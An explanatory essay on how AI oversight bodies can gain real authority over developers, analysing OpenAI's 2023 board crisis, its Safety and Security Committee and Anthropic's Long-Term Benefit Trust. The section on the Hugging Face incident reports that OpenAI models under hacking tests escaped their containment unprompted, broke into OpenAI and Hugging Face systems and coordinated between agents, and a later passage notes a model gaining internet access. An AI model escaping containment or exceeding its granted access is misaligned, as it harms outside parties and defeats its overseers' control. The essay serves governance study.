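# How to give AI oversight bodies real power over the companies they oversee

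## Why legal power can fail in use

An oversight body is a committee, trust, board, foundation or regulator whose job is to check a company's decisions without running the company. Several developers of advanced artificial intelligence have set one up, reasoning that a firm racing to build a powerful and possibly dangerous technology should not be the only judge of when to slow down. But the people being checked have two advantages. They have operational control, meaning day-to-day command of the staff, systems, information and releases, and most of them also have a financial interest in the company's growth. An oversight body can therefore have every legal right it needs and still lose a dispute with them. The best-documented case is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in November 2023.

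### The dismissal that lasted four days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital, and kept the nonprofit's board as the governing body for the whole group. Most of the directors were independent, and those who were held no shares. Microsoft, the largest investor, put in $13 billion over three deals.

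On Friday 17 November 2023, the board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four directors voted unanimously to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in doing their job. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he quit. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

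Microsoft had no warning of Altman's firing. Within 24 hours, it had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff, The American Bazaar reported from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

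By Monday, OpenAI's staff had written a letter threatening to leave unless the whole board resigned, and saying that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, as Fortune (2023) reported. About 500 people signed at first, and by the afternoon more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had. Sutskever signed, though he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Murati also signed, as Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* noted. She had moved so quickly to bring Altman back that the board had already replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 recounts in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

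Many employees also had a financial stake in the outcome. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of stock from employees and other holders, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, that they expected no sale or a lower price. The sale resumed after Altman returned, as Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, and it closed in February 2024 at the original valuation. Loyalty to Altman, the share sale and fear that the company would collapse all gave employees a reason to sign, and nobody has separated their effects.

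Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed.

### What went wrong

In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

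That account comes from a review commissioned by the board that took over after the reversal. Testimony at the 2026 trial does not contradict it outright, but makes trust and safety seem harder to separate, because a board cannot oversee safety using reports it does not believe. In a report for his fellow directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI, as Piedmont Exedra reported. Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This evidence came from a bitter lawsuit, and much of it helped Musk's side.

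The directors caused part of their own defeat. They moved fast, made no full inquiry, gave Altman no chance to answer and did not warn the people the company depended on. The staff complained that they had seen no evidence against him, and Nadella could not get clear answers either. The board might have kept more of the staff if it had published its reasons and chosen a successor who wanted the job. But preparation also carried a risk, because consulting the executives or Microsoft would probably have meant consulting Altman, and he and his allies could then have organised before the vote instead of after it.

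The managers controlled the flow of information to the board. They also had influence over the staff. McCauley testified to hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft had the money, a licence to OpenAI's technology and an employment offer ready. If the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of an organisation with few people in it, while the staff who left did similar work at a company the board had no power over. Sutskever said in court that he had changed his position because he feared OpenAI would be destroyed. Murati distrusted Altman but wanted him back because she thought the company would fall apart without him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her testimony that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

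None of this settles whether Altman deserved to be fired. The answer hardly matters for designing an oversight body, because a body that cannot enforce a lawful but mistaken decision will not be able to enforce a correct one either.

The staff's role also complicates a popular remedy. *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (Ferreras, 2025) argues that outside regulators will always lag because insiders learn much more about AI, much sooner, and it proposes giving employees a chamber with a veto over the firm's main strategic decisions. Insiders do know more. But the one time OpenAI's employees acted as a bloc against its board, which was the company's overseer, they did so to reverse the board's decision while a share sale was pending. Workers can be a check on management, but anyone designing such a chamber would first have to look at what the workers own.

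### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997) give a theory of this gap in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Their model has one superior and one subordinate, and it shows how the superior can have formal authority while the subordinate has real authority. One of their examples is a board of directors and its management.

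The pair can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates, and at least one of them is bad enough that choosing blind is worse than doing nothing. The superior learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*; each can raise the odds by working harder at it. If the superior knows the facts, she picks the project she likes best and his opinion is irrelevant. If only the subordinate knows them, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because his choice will probably do her some good while a guess of her own could do her harm. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

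*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B*

where *B* is the value to her of her own favourite project and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of that value she gets from his.

Suppose, for example, that a board's directors have the same legal power over every matter but understand only one in five (*E* = 0.2), while the managers understand nine in ten (*e* = 0.9). The directors then decide 20% of matters and the managers decide 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to propose anything.

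Aghion and Tirole also argue that real authority shifts to subordinates when a superior is overloaded or short of time. An overloaded superior investigates each matter less, and one with little time is more likely to approve without checking. Both conditions fit part-time directors at a fast-moving AI company well. In their model, a subordinate whose aims are far from his superior's does better to keep information to himself, since a well-informed superior would overrule him. An oversight body should therefore expect the least help from the managers it has most reason to check.

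In a footnote, the two economists describe how the superior can avoid approving proposals blindly. She does so in the basic model only because any serious proposal is at least as good for her as nothing. If one of the proposals could do real damage, she can refuse them all until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the damaging one. This works only if she can verify the evidence, but it means that even an overseer who starts out knowing very little can use a right to refuse to get information.

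The basic model fits the years when OpenAI's directors were learning things late. It fits the four days in November less well, because by then the directors had made up their minds and overruled management. A variant in the same paper fits those days better. In it, the superior can step in only after the subordinate has acted, and she loses something by reversing course, so she does it only when she would lose more by leaving things alone. OpenAI's directors misjudged how much they would lose and found out after the vote. Aghion and Tirole also quote an older definition by Herbert Simon, under which a boss has authority only over the orders that the worker is prepared to accept. OpenAI's staff were not prepared to accept Altman's dismissal.

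### Where formal authority comes from in a company

A company's board of directors oversees its management. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it itself, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its particularly important tasks. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the company's founding document. The directors have wide powers over the rest. A nonprofit has no owners, so it has no shareholders who could replace its board or support it.

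Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person, a company or a stated purpose. Schizer said that for nonprofit directors, this includes fidelity to the mission. OpenAI's directors could therefore lawfully put the mission ahead of investors' returns. But the duty governs how directors use their power and does not give them information or staff.

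A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its activities affect. OpenAI's commercial arm, which its nonprofit controls, has been a PBC since October 2025, and Anthropic is one too. "Balance" is such a loose word that a director who nearly always favours growth and one who nearly always favours caution can both argue that they are complying.

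Companies can also issue classes of shares with different voting and economic rights. Holders of one class might elect most of the directors but have no claim on the profits, which go to holders of another class who elect the remaining directors. This lets a founder keep control after selling most of the company. It also lets an outside body with no stake in the share price choose directors, which is the idea behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

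### Seven questions to ask of any oversight body

All these devices create formal authority. Whether it turns into real authority depends on the answers to seven questions.

1. **Who can amend the body's powers?** If managers and shareholders can rewrite the charter on their own, they have no need to defy the body. They can vote its powers away.
2. **Who picks and removes its members?** A chief executive who fills the seats can get agreement without ever breaking a rule.
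3. **Which actions need its consent?** Without a rule that an action must wait for approval, the body hears of it afterwards and has to pay the cost of reversing it.
4. **What does it see?** Members who rely on management's summaries will mostly approve what management proposes.
5. **Who pays for it?** Technical staff and lawyers cost money, and a company that controls the budget can leave the body with neither.
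6. **Who enforces its decisions?** Someone has to carry out an order to stop, and a court or regulator may have to compel them.
7. **Will it act when acting is costly?** As Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, a legal right to intervene is different from actually intervening.

Good answers to six of these questions do not make up for a bad answer to the seventh, because an effective decision depends on all seven. The body must still have its powers, its members must be willing to use them, the matter must reach them in time, they must understand it, and the company must then obey. If, for illustration, each of the seven conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding, all seven would hold only 48% of the time. If six were certain and the other had a 10% chance, the body would succeed one time in ten, even though the average chance was 87%. The real chances are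 probably lower, since insiders know the company well and can choose which weakness to exploit.

OpenAI's board in 2023 would have scored well on several of the seven criteria. Its independent directors held no shares, it clearly had the right to dismiss the chief executive, and it acted unanimously against a popular leader, which few boards would do. It was weak on information and weaker on enforcement, because it needed the cooperation of people who preferred to leave. Once they refused to cooperate, the board also lost its willingness to act.

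## Judging OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's main overseer today is its Safety and Security Committee, a small group of part-time directors from the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee has good legal protection. The company cannot change the committee's powers alone, and the committee can stop a release that OpenAI's own risk rules would allow. Its membership and staffing are weaker, and outsiders know almost nothing about what it sees. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, nobody outside could tell whether the committee had heard about the weeks of warnings.

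When the board formed the committee in 2024, its members included Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. He was no longer a member by September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) presented an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, who ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had also sat on the 2023 board, the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests, and it could delay a launch.

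### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. Both then agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the full text of California's version.

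The Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell major assets, or amend its charter in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm. It needs the same approval to create new shares that carry the right to vote on directors, with some exceptions for acquisitions.

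On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors must usually balance it against shareholders' financial interests. A director who votes for a costly delay can therefore justify the vote to angry investors. The mission is vague, though, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the version in its latest tax filing. The agreement ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form cannot amend, so the filing is weaker evidence than some critics think that OpenAI has removed safety from its mission.

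The committee belongs to the Foundation, and OpenAI promised a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand safeguards, or a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the launch. This matters because company staff write those thresholds in advance, for dangers they have already thought of. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on safety.

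OpenAI also promised resources, and on paper the terms strongly favor the overseer. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's view prevails, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent.

### Who can change these powers

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in the Class N rights. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The attorney general can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to examine the transactions that need 21 days' notice. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

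Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives state lawyers time to object and, if they have grounds, to go to the San Francisco court that both sides chose for disputes. This makes a quiet amendment difficult, a protection that most corporate promises lack.

The weak point is the Foundation's own board. It can consent to changes and even give up the Class N shares, on which its appointment and approval rights depend. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so when the agreement requires both institutions to consent, mostly the same people decide for both. The attorneys general are the only parties to these arrangements without a seat at the company.

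### Nine directors on both boards

OpenAI had a year to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The critical *OpenAI Report Card* notes that it appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined as directors in July, sit on both boards.

Kolter and Christiano hold only two of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. If they wanted the Foundation to remove a company director, and a simple majority were enough, they would need four more votes, all from people who sit on the company's board themselves. The committee may have the same problem. If its 2024 members have all stayed, three of its five members are also company directors.

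Christiano is an unusual choice for a company. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (keeping AI systems' goals in line with people's) from 2017 to 2021 and founded a nonprofit in the same field. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. On the day he joined, he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

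Managers who wanted only agreeable overseers would not have picked him. The Foundation also says its governance is stronger with people who challenge prevailing assumptions. But he also asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard when the committee publishes so little.

Several of the other directors have business ties to the company. *OpenAI Report Card* lists D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 agreement. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The company's board itself decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps give it.

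The Foundation also has a financial interest. It received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, which implies a company worth about $500 billion, and it gets more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold, to $5 trillion or more, within 15 years. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by advocacy groups and a former OpenAI employee, warned that this could bias the committee toward speed. The duty to consider only the mission only partly protects against this, because directors could tell themselves that more money for charity serves the mission too.

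The advantage of overlap is that directors who also sit on the company's board learn of its plans early and do not have to rely on a summary for the Foundation. OpenAI could keep that benefit with fewer shared directors, since Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings without being directors there.

### Approval or review

The value of the approval right depends on when the safety committee can use it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 rules for dangerous capabilities, staff test a model and write up the results. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint for one-year terms, studies the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision on release, and can do so without the group's participation. The safety committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may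 reverse a decision "where necessary".

That is a power of review, which differs from a consent right in what happens when the overseer does nothing. If the committee is busy, confused or still waiting for data, a consent right holds up the launch, while a power of review lets it go ahead. The committee must then find the votes to reverse the launch, possibly after customers have started using the model.

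The 2025 agreement uses the stronger word "approval", but it defines the right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the *Preparedness Framework* is the most detailed public account of that practice. The exact terms are in a board resolution of September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had not published either document by September 2026 or explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. The campaign could not establish, for example, whether the committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

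OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, also suggests that the committee reviews rather than approves. It still refers readers to the 2025 release procedure. The committee receives material updates to the framework "for oversight", whereas in 2024 OpenAI had promised an integrated safety framework that the committee would approve.

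Kolter's testimony suggests that the practice is stricter than the text. In May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, the committee held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. If the committee holds a final review before every major launch and the company waits for it, the committee has something close to a consent right. Asking for more data before agreeing is the tactic Aghion and Tirole describe for a superior who starts out knowing little.

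OpenAI's executives did not resist the committee's two delays, perhaps because they accept its authority, or perhaps because it has never asked for anything that hurt the company. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately lowered. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face.

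OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before the break-in. In May a team noticed AI agents from separate tests communicating with each other, according to Not For Private Gain, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later. After the break-in, OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

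OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the events of May, June and early July. Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents by 10 September, according to a reposted story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

Either management told the committee in June and the committee let the tests go on, or management did not tell it and the committee's information rights failed when it most needed them. OpenAI could fairly reply that the early trouble looked like a routine engineering fault, which no board committee would expect to hear about. But that means the people running the tests were deciding what their overseer would learn. Kolter's right to information does not solve this, because he gets what the directors get. If executives do not know about a problem or do not take it to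 the board, he will not hear of it through that right.

The incident also involved models OpenAI had not yet released. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure named in the 2025 agreement is halting a release. It is unclear whether the committee could have ordered staff to stop an internal test. If it mainly reviews launches, it would have examined these models only after they had done the damage.

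### The training pauses and the Astra launch

OpenAI did slow down afterwards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in OpenAI's framework. The company restarted its largest training run ten days later. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

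OpenAI made sacrifices to pause, and it deserves credit for that. If the committee asked for the pauses, they are the best evidence so far that it has real authority. If executives chose to pause and then informed the committee, the pauses show only that the executives were willing to slow down that summer. They don't show that the committee can slow down executives who are unwilling, which is the purpose of an oversight body.

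Astra was a harder test of the committee's willingness to act. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, and OpenAI launched it within days. The *Preparedness Framework* did not list safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. Shortly before the launch, Not For Private Gain observed that OpenAI had still not made the update and was choosing safeguards for Astra as it went along. The committee had the right to insist on the written standard before the launch. It may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the safeguards were good enough, but it has not published its reasons.

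### Staff, secrecy and OpenAI's answers

The committee consisted of a few part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive.

Taylor gave OpenAI's view in court, saying that research and safety were the company's job and calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is partly reasonable, since the company has the experts and the models, and it would be wasteful to build a rival laboratory inside the Foundation to repeat their research. But the committee does need a few people who can read a test report and notice what is missing, and whose careers do not depend on the executives who sent it.

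The Foundation can afford to hire specialists. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost 2% of that $1 billion. The Foundation could also demand staff from the company under the support agreement. If it has not done so, one likely reason is that most of the directors who would make the demand also sit on the company board that would receive it.

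Without staff, the committee depends on the company's safety teams and on employees who are willing to speak up. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They then wrote to the committee, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warning that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said their contacts with outside experts had followed the norms of the time. This is one side of an employment dispute, but a committee with no staff loses a great deal if employees become afraid to write to it.

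Outside evaluators could fill part of the gap. In November OpenAI began a pilot that lets four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on its premises, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The evaluators would help the committee most if they could report to it directly, without an executive reading the findings first.

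OpenAI has had two obvious chances to answer the charge of secrecy. The first was a post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how OpenAI contains models during research, reviews them before staff and then the public can use them, and responds to incidents, but has no section devoted to the committee. The second is the annual public report on progress toward the mission, which OpenAI promised the attorneys general. The first of these reports was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not yet published it in September, when Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the report to disclose how the committee had learned of incidents, when it had used its powers and what staff it had. A report without those facts could still comply with the agreement, but outsiders would be unable to judge the committee.

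### If the company ignored a halt order

If the committee ordered a halt and the chief executive refused, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, who could replace him, or the attorneys general could go to court. Either would take longer than launching a model. In the meantime, the outcome would depend on the staff, who defeated the board in 2023 by refusing to accept Altman's dismissal.

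A halt would require much less of employees, however. They would wait a few weeks with their jobs and shares intact, and some would welcome it. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

Technical controls could help too. OpenAI reported in November that it now has a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The committee could enforce a halt almost immediately if it could give that order itself, but if it must ask an executive to do so, it still depends on the people it oversees.

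Public investigators have powers that the committee lacks. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and that in October the Federal Trade Commission served OpenAI with a formal demand for documents on its safety incidents.

### What a share listing would change

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Class N rights or the committee's contract. But the company could rearrange its share classes beforehand, with the consent of the Foundation's board, which overlaps with its own. Not For Private Gain has therefore asked OpenAI to confirm that the rights and the contract will survive.

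A listing could also make directors easier to remove. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that the company's charter lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to support it, because the other holders would have 74% of the shares and need 66.7%. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, fewer than eight in ten would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so investors could not install their own candidates. But they could remove a director for being cautious, and the other directors would know that the same could happen to them.

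A public listing would also increase the pressure on everyone else. Outsiders can now only guess what a delay costs OpenAI. After a listing, employees and directors would see the cost in the share price on the day the news came out. But a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose who controls it and what risks it faces, so OpenAI's prospectus may contain more about the committee's contract than critics have obtained in a year of asking.

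## Judging Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but cannot itself stop a release. It chooses most of the company's directors and has to work through them, which is slow. Its trustees should have no financial interest in Anthropic, which makes them more independent than OpenAI's overseers, most of whom also sit on OpenAI's own board. But since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its founders and employees, whom the trust exists to check, have together been able to overrule it.

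### Five classes of shares

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The company has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
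| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |

Most shareholder decisions are general matters, including who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. The founders own roughly a tenth of the company, but they win any general vote on which most of them agree. If they cannot agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). New share sales do not dilute the 50.1%, and a founder who gives away nearly all of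 their stock keeps the same say.

Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. The board would then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL. Companies once used such staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one year.

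The listing took more power from investors than from the trust. Previously, holders of preferred stock, which venture investors usually buy, elected one director, and common shareholders elected two. The founders' vote now decides all three seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Neither company has a general vote, and their Class N shares convert to Class A only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

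This means Anthropic's investors cannot vote out a cautious director whom the trust has elected, whereas investors in a listed OpenAI could remove cautious directors. An angry fund manager at Anthropic could only sell the stock.

### The trustees

The trust dates from 2023, when Anthropic created Class T stock at the close of a funding round. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, calls for independent trustees who have no financial interest in the company and know about fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

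The Trust has five seats, and four were filled when Anthropic listed. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

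The trustees' lack of a financial interest matters because the founders' interest is so large. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still keep about $4 billion worth. However sincere the founders are about safety, someone without that money at stake should be able to question them.

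However, the rule covers only the trustees, and the directors would vote on stopping a release. Anyone judging the trust should also ask what stock its chosen directors own.

The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Sitting trustees now choose new ones by majority vote, but they may keep choosing people similar to the first trustees.

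The trustees must also give the board's nominating committee advance notice before appointing a new trustee. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most board seats, so the trust's own power allowed a senior manager to join the committee. Management could use the advance notice to lobby against a candidate.

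Trustees serve one-year terms, which the other trustees can renew without limit. Because management doesn't control renewals, it can't use them to remove a trustee who opposes a launch. The greater risks are that a majority of trustees drops a dissenter and that members leave before they understand the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. By late October he was no longer a trustee. Half of the trustees in office at the listing had served for less than six months.

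None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This matters less than it would for OpenAI's committee, because the trustees choose directors and do not judge test results. Bernanke has also run an independent institution in a crisis. But the trustees need to recognise a dangerous model before they can decide that their directors have handled it badly, and for that they need expert advice.

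The advice will cost money, and the Class T share pays no dividends. Because the trust earns nothing from Anthropic's success, it avoids the OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest, but Anthropic or an outside donor has to pay for any staff.

### How long the trust's majority lasted

The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. On 14 April it used that right to appoint Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted.

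In May another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. His departure ended the trust's actual majority after less than seven weeks, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had gone through the company's charter.

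Zinner notes that under the final prospectus, filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own authority, which is less than a majority.

### If the trust wants a release stopped

Suppose tests suggest a new model could help someone build a weapon. Management thinks the safeguards are good enough and plans to launch in two weeks, but the trustees disagree.

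Before the trustees can act on a model launch, they must find out about it. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions. According to loops, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Selling access to a model may not count as transferring it, so the trustees might hear of the launch only if a director or manager chose to tell them.

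Even when they are informed, the trustees cannot give management orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can offer advice, but if management rejects it, they need directors who will act.

Boards supervise managers, so Anthropic's directors could presumably insist on deciding about the launch. But Frazier had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on a risky release. OpenAI's committee at least has a written, if limited, right of approval, while a worried director at Anthropic might have to demand a vote. The obvious people to do so are the members of the board's safety and risk committee, who in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected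 both, but neither comes from AI research.

The directors chosen by the trust are also free to disagree with it. They owe their duties to Anthropic, and must balance shareholders' returns against the company's mission even on safety questions, whereas OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on those questions. An Anthropic director could weigh the same evidence as the trustees and vote in good conscience to launch a model they oppose launching.

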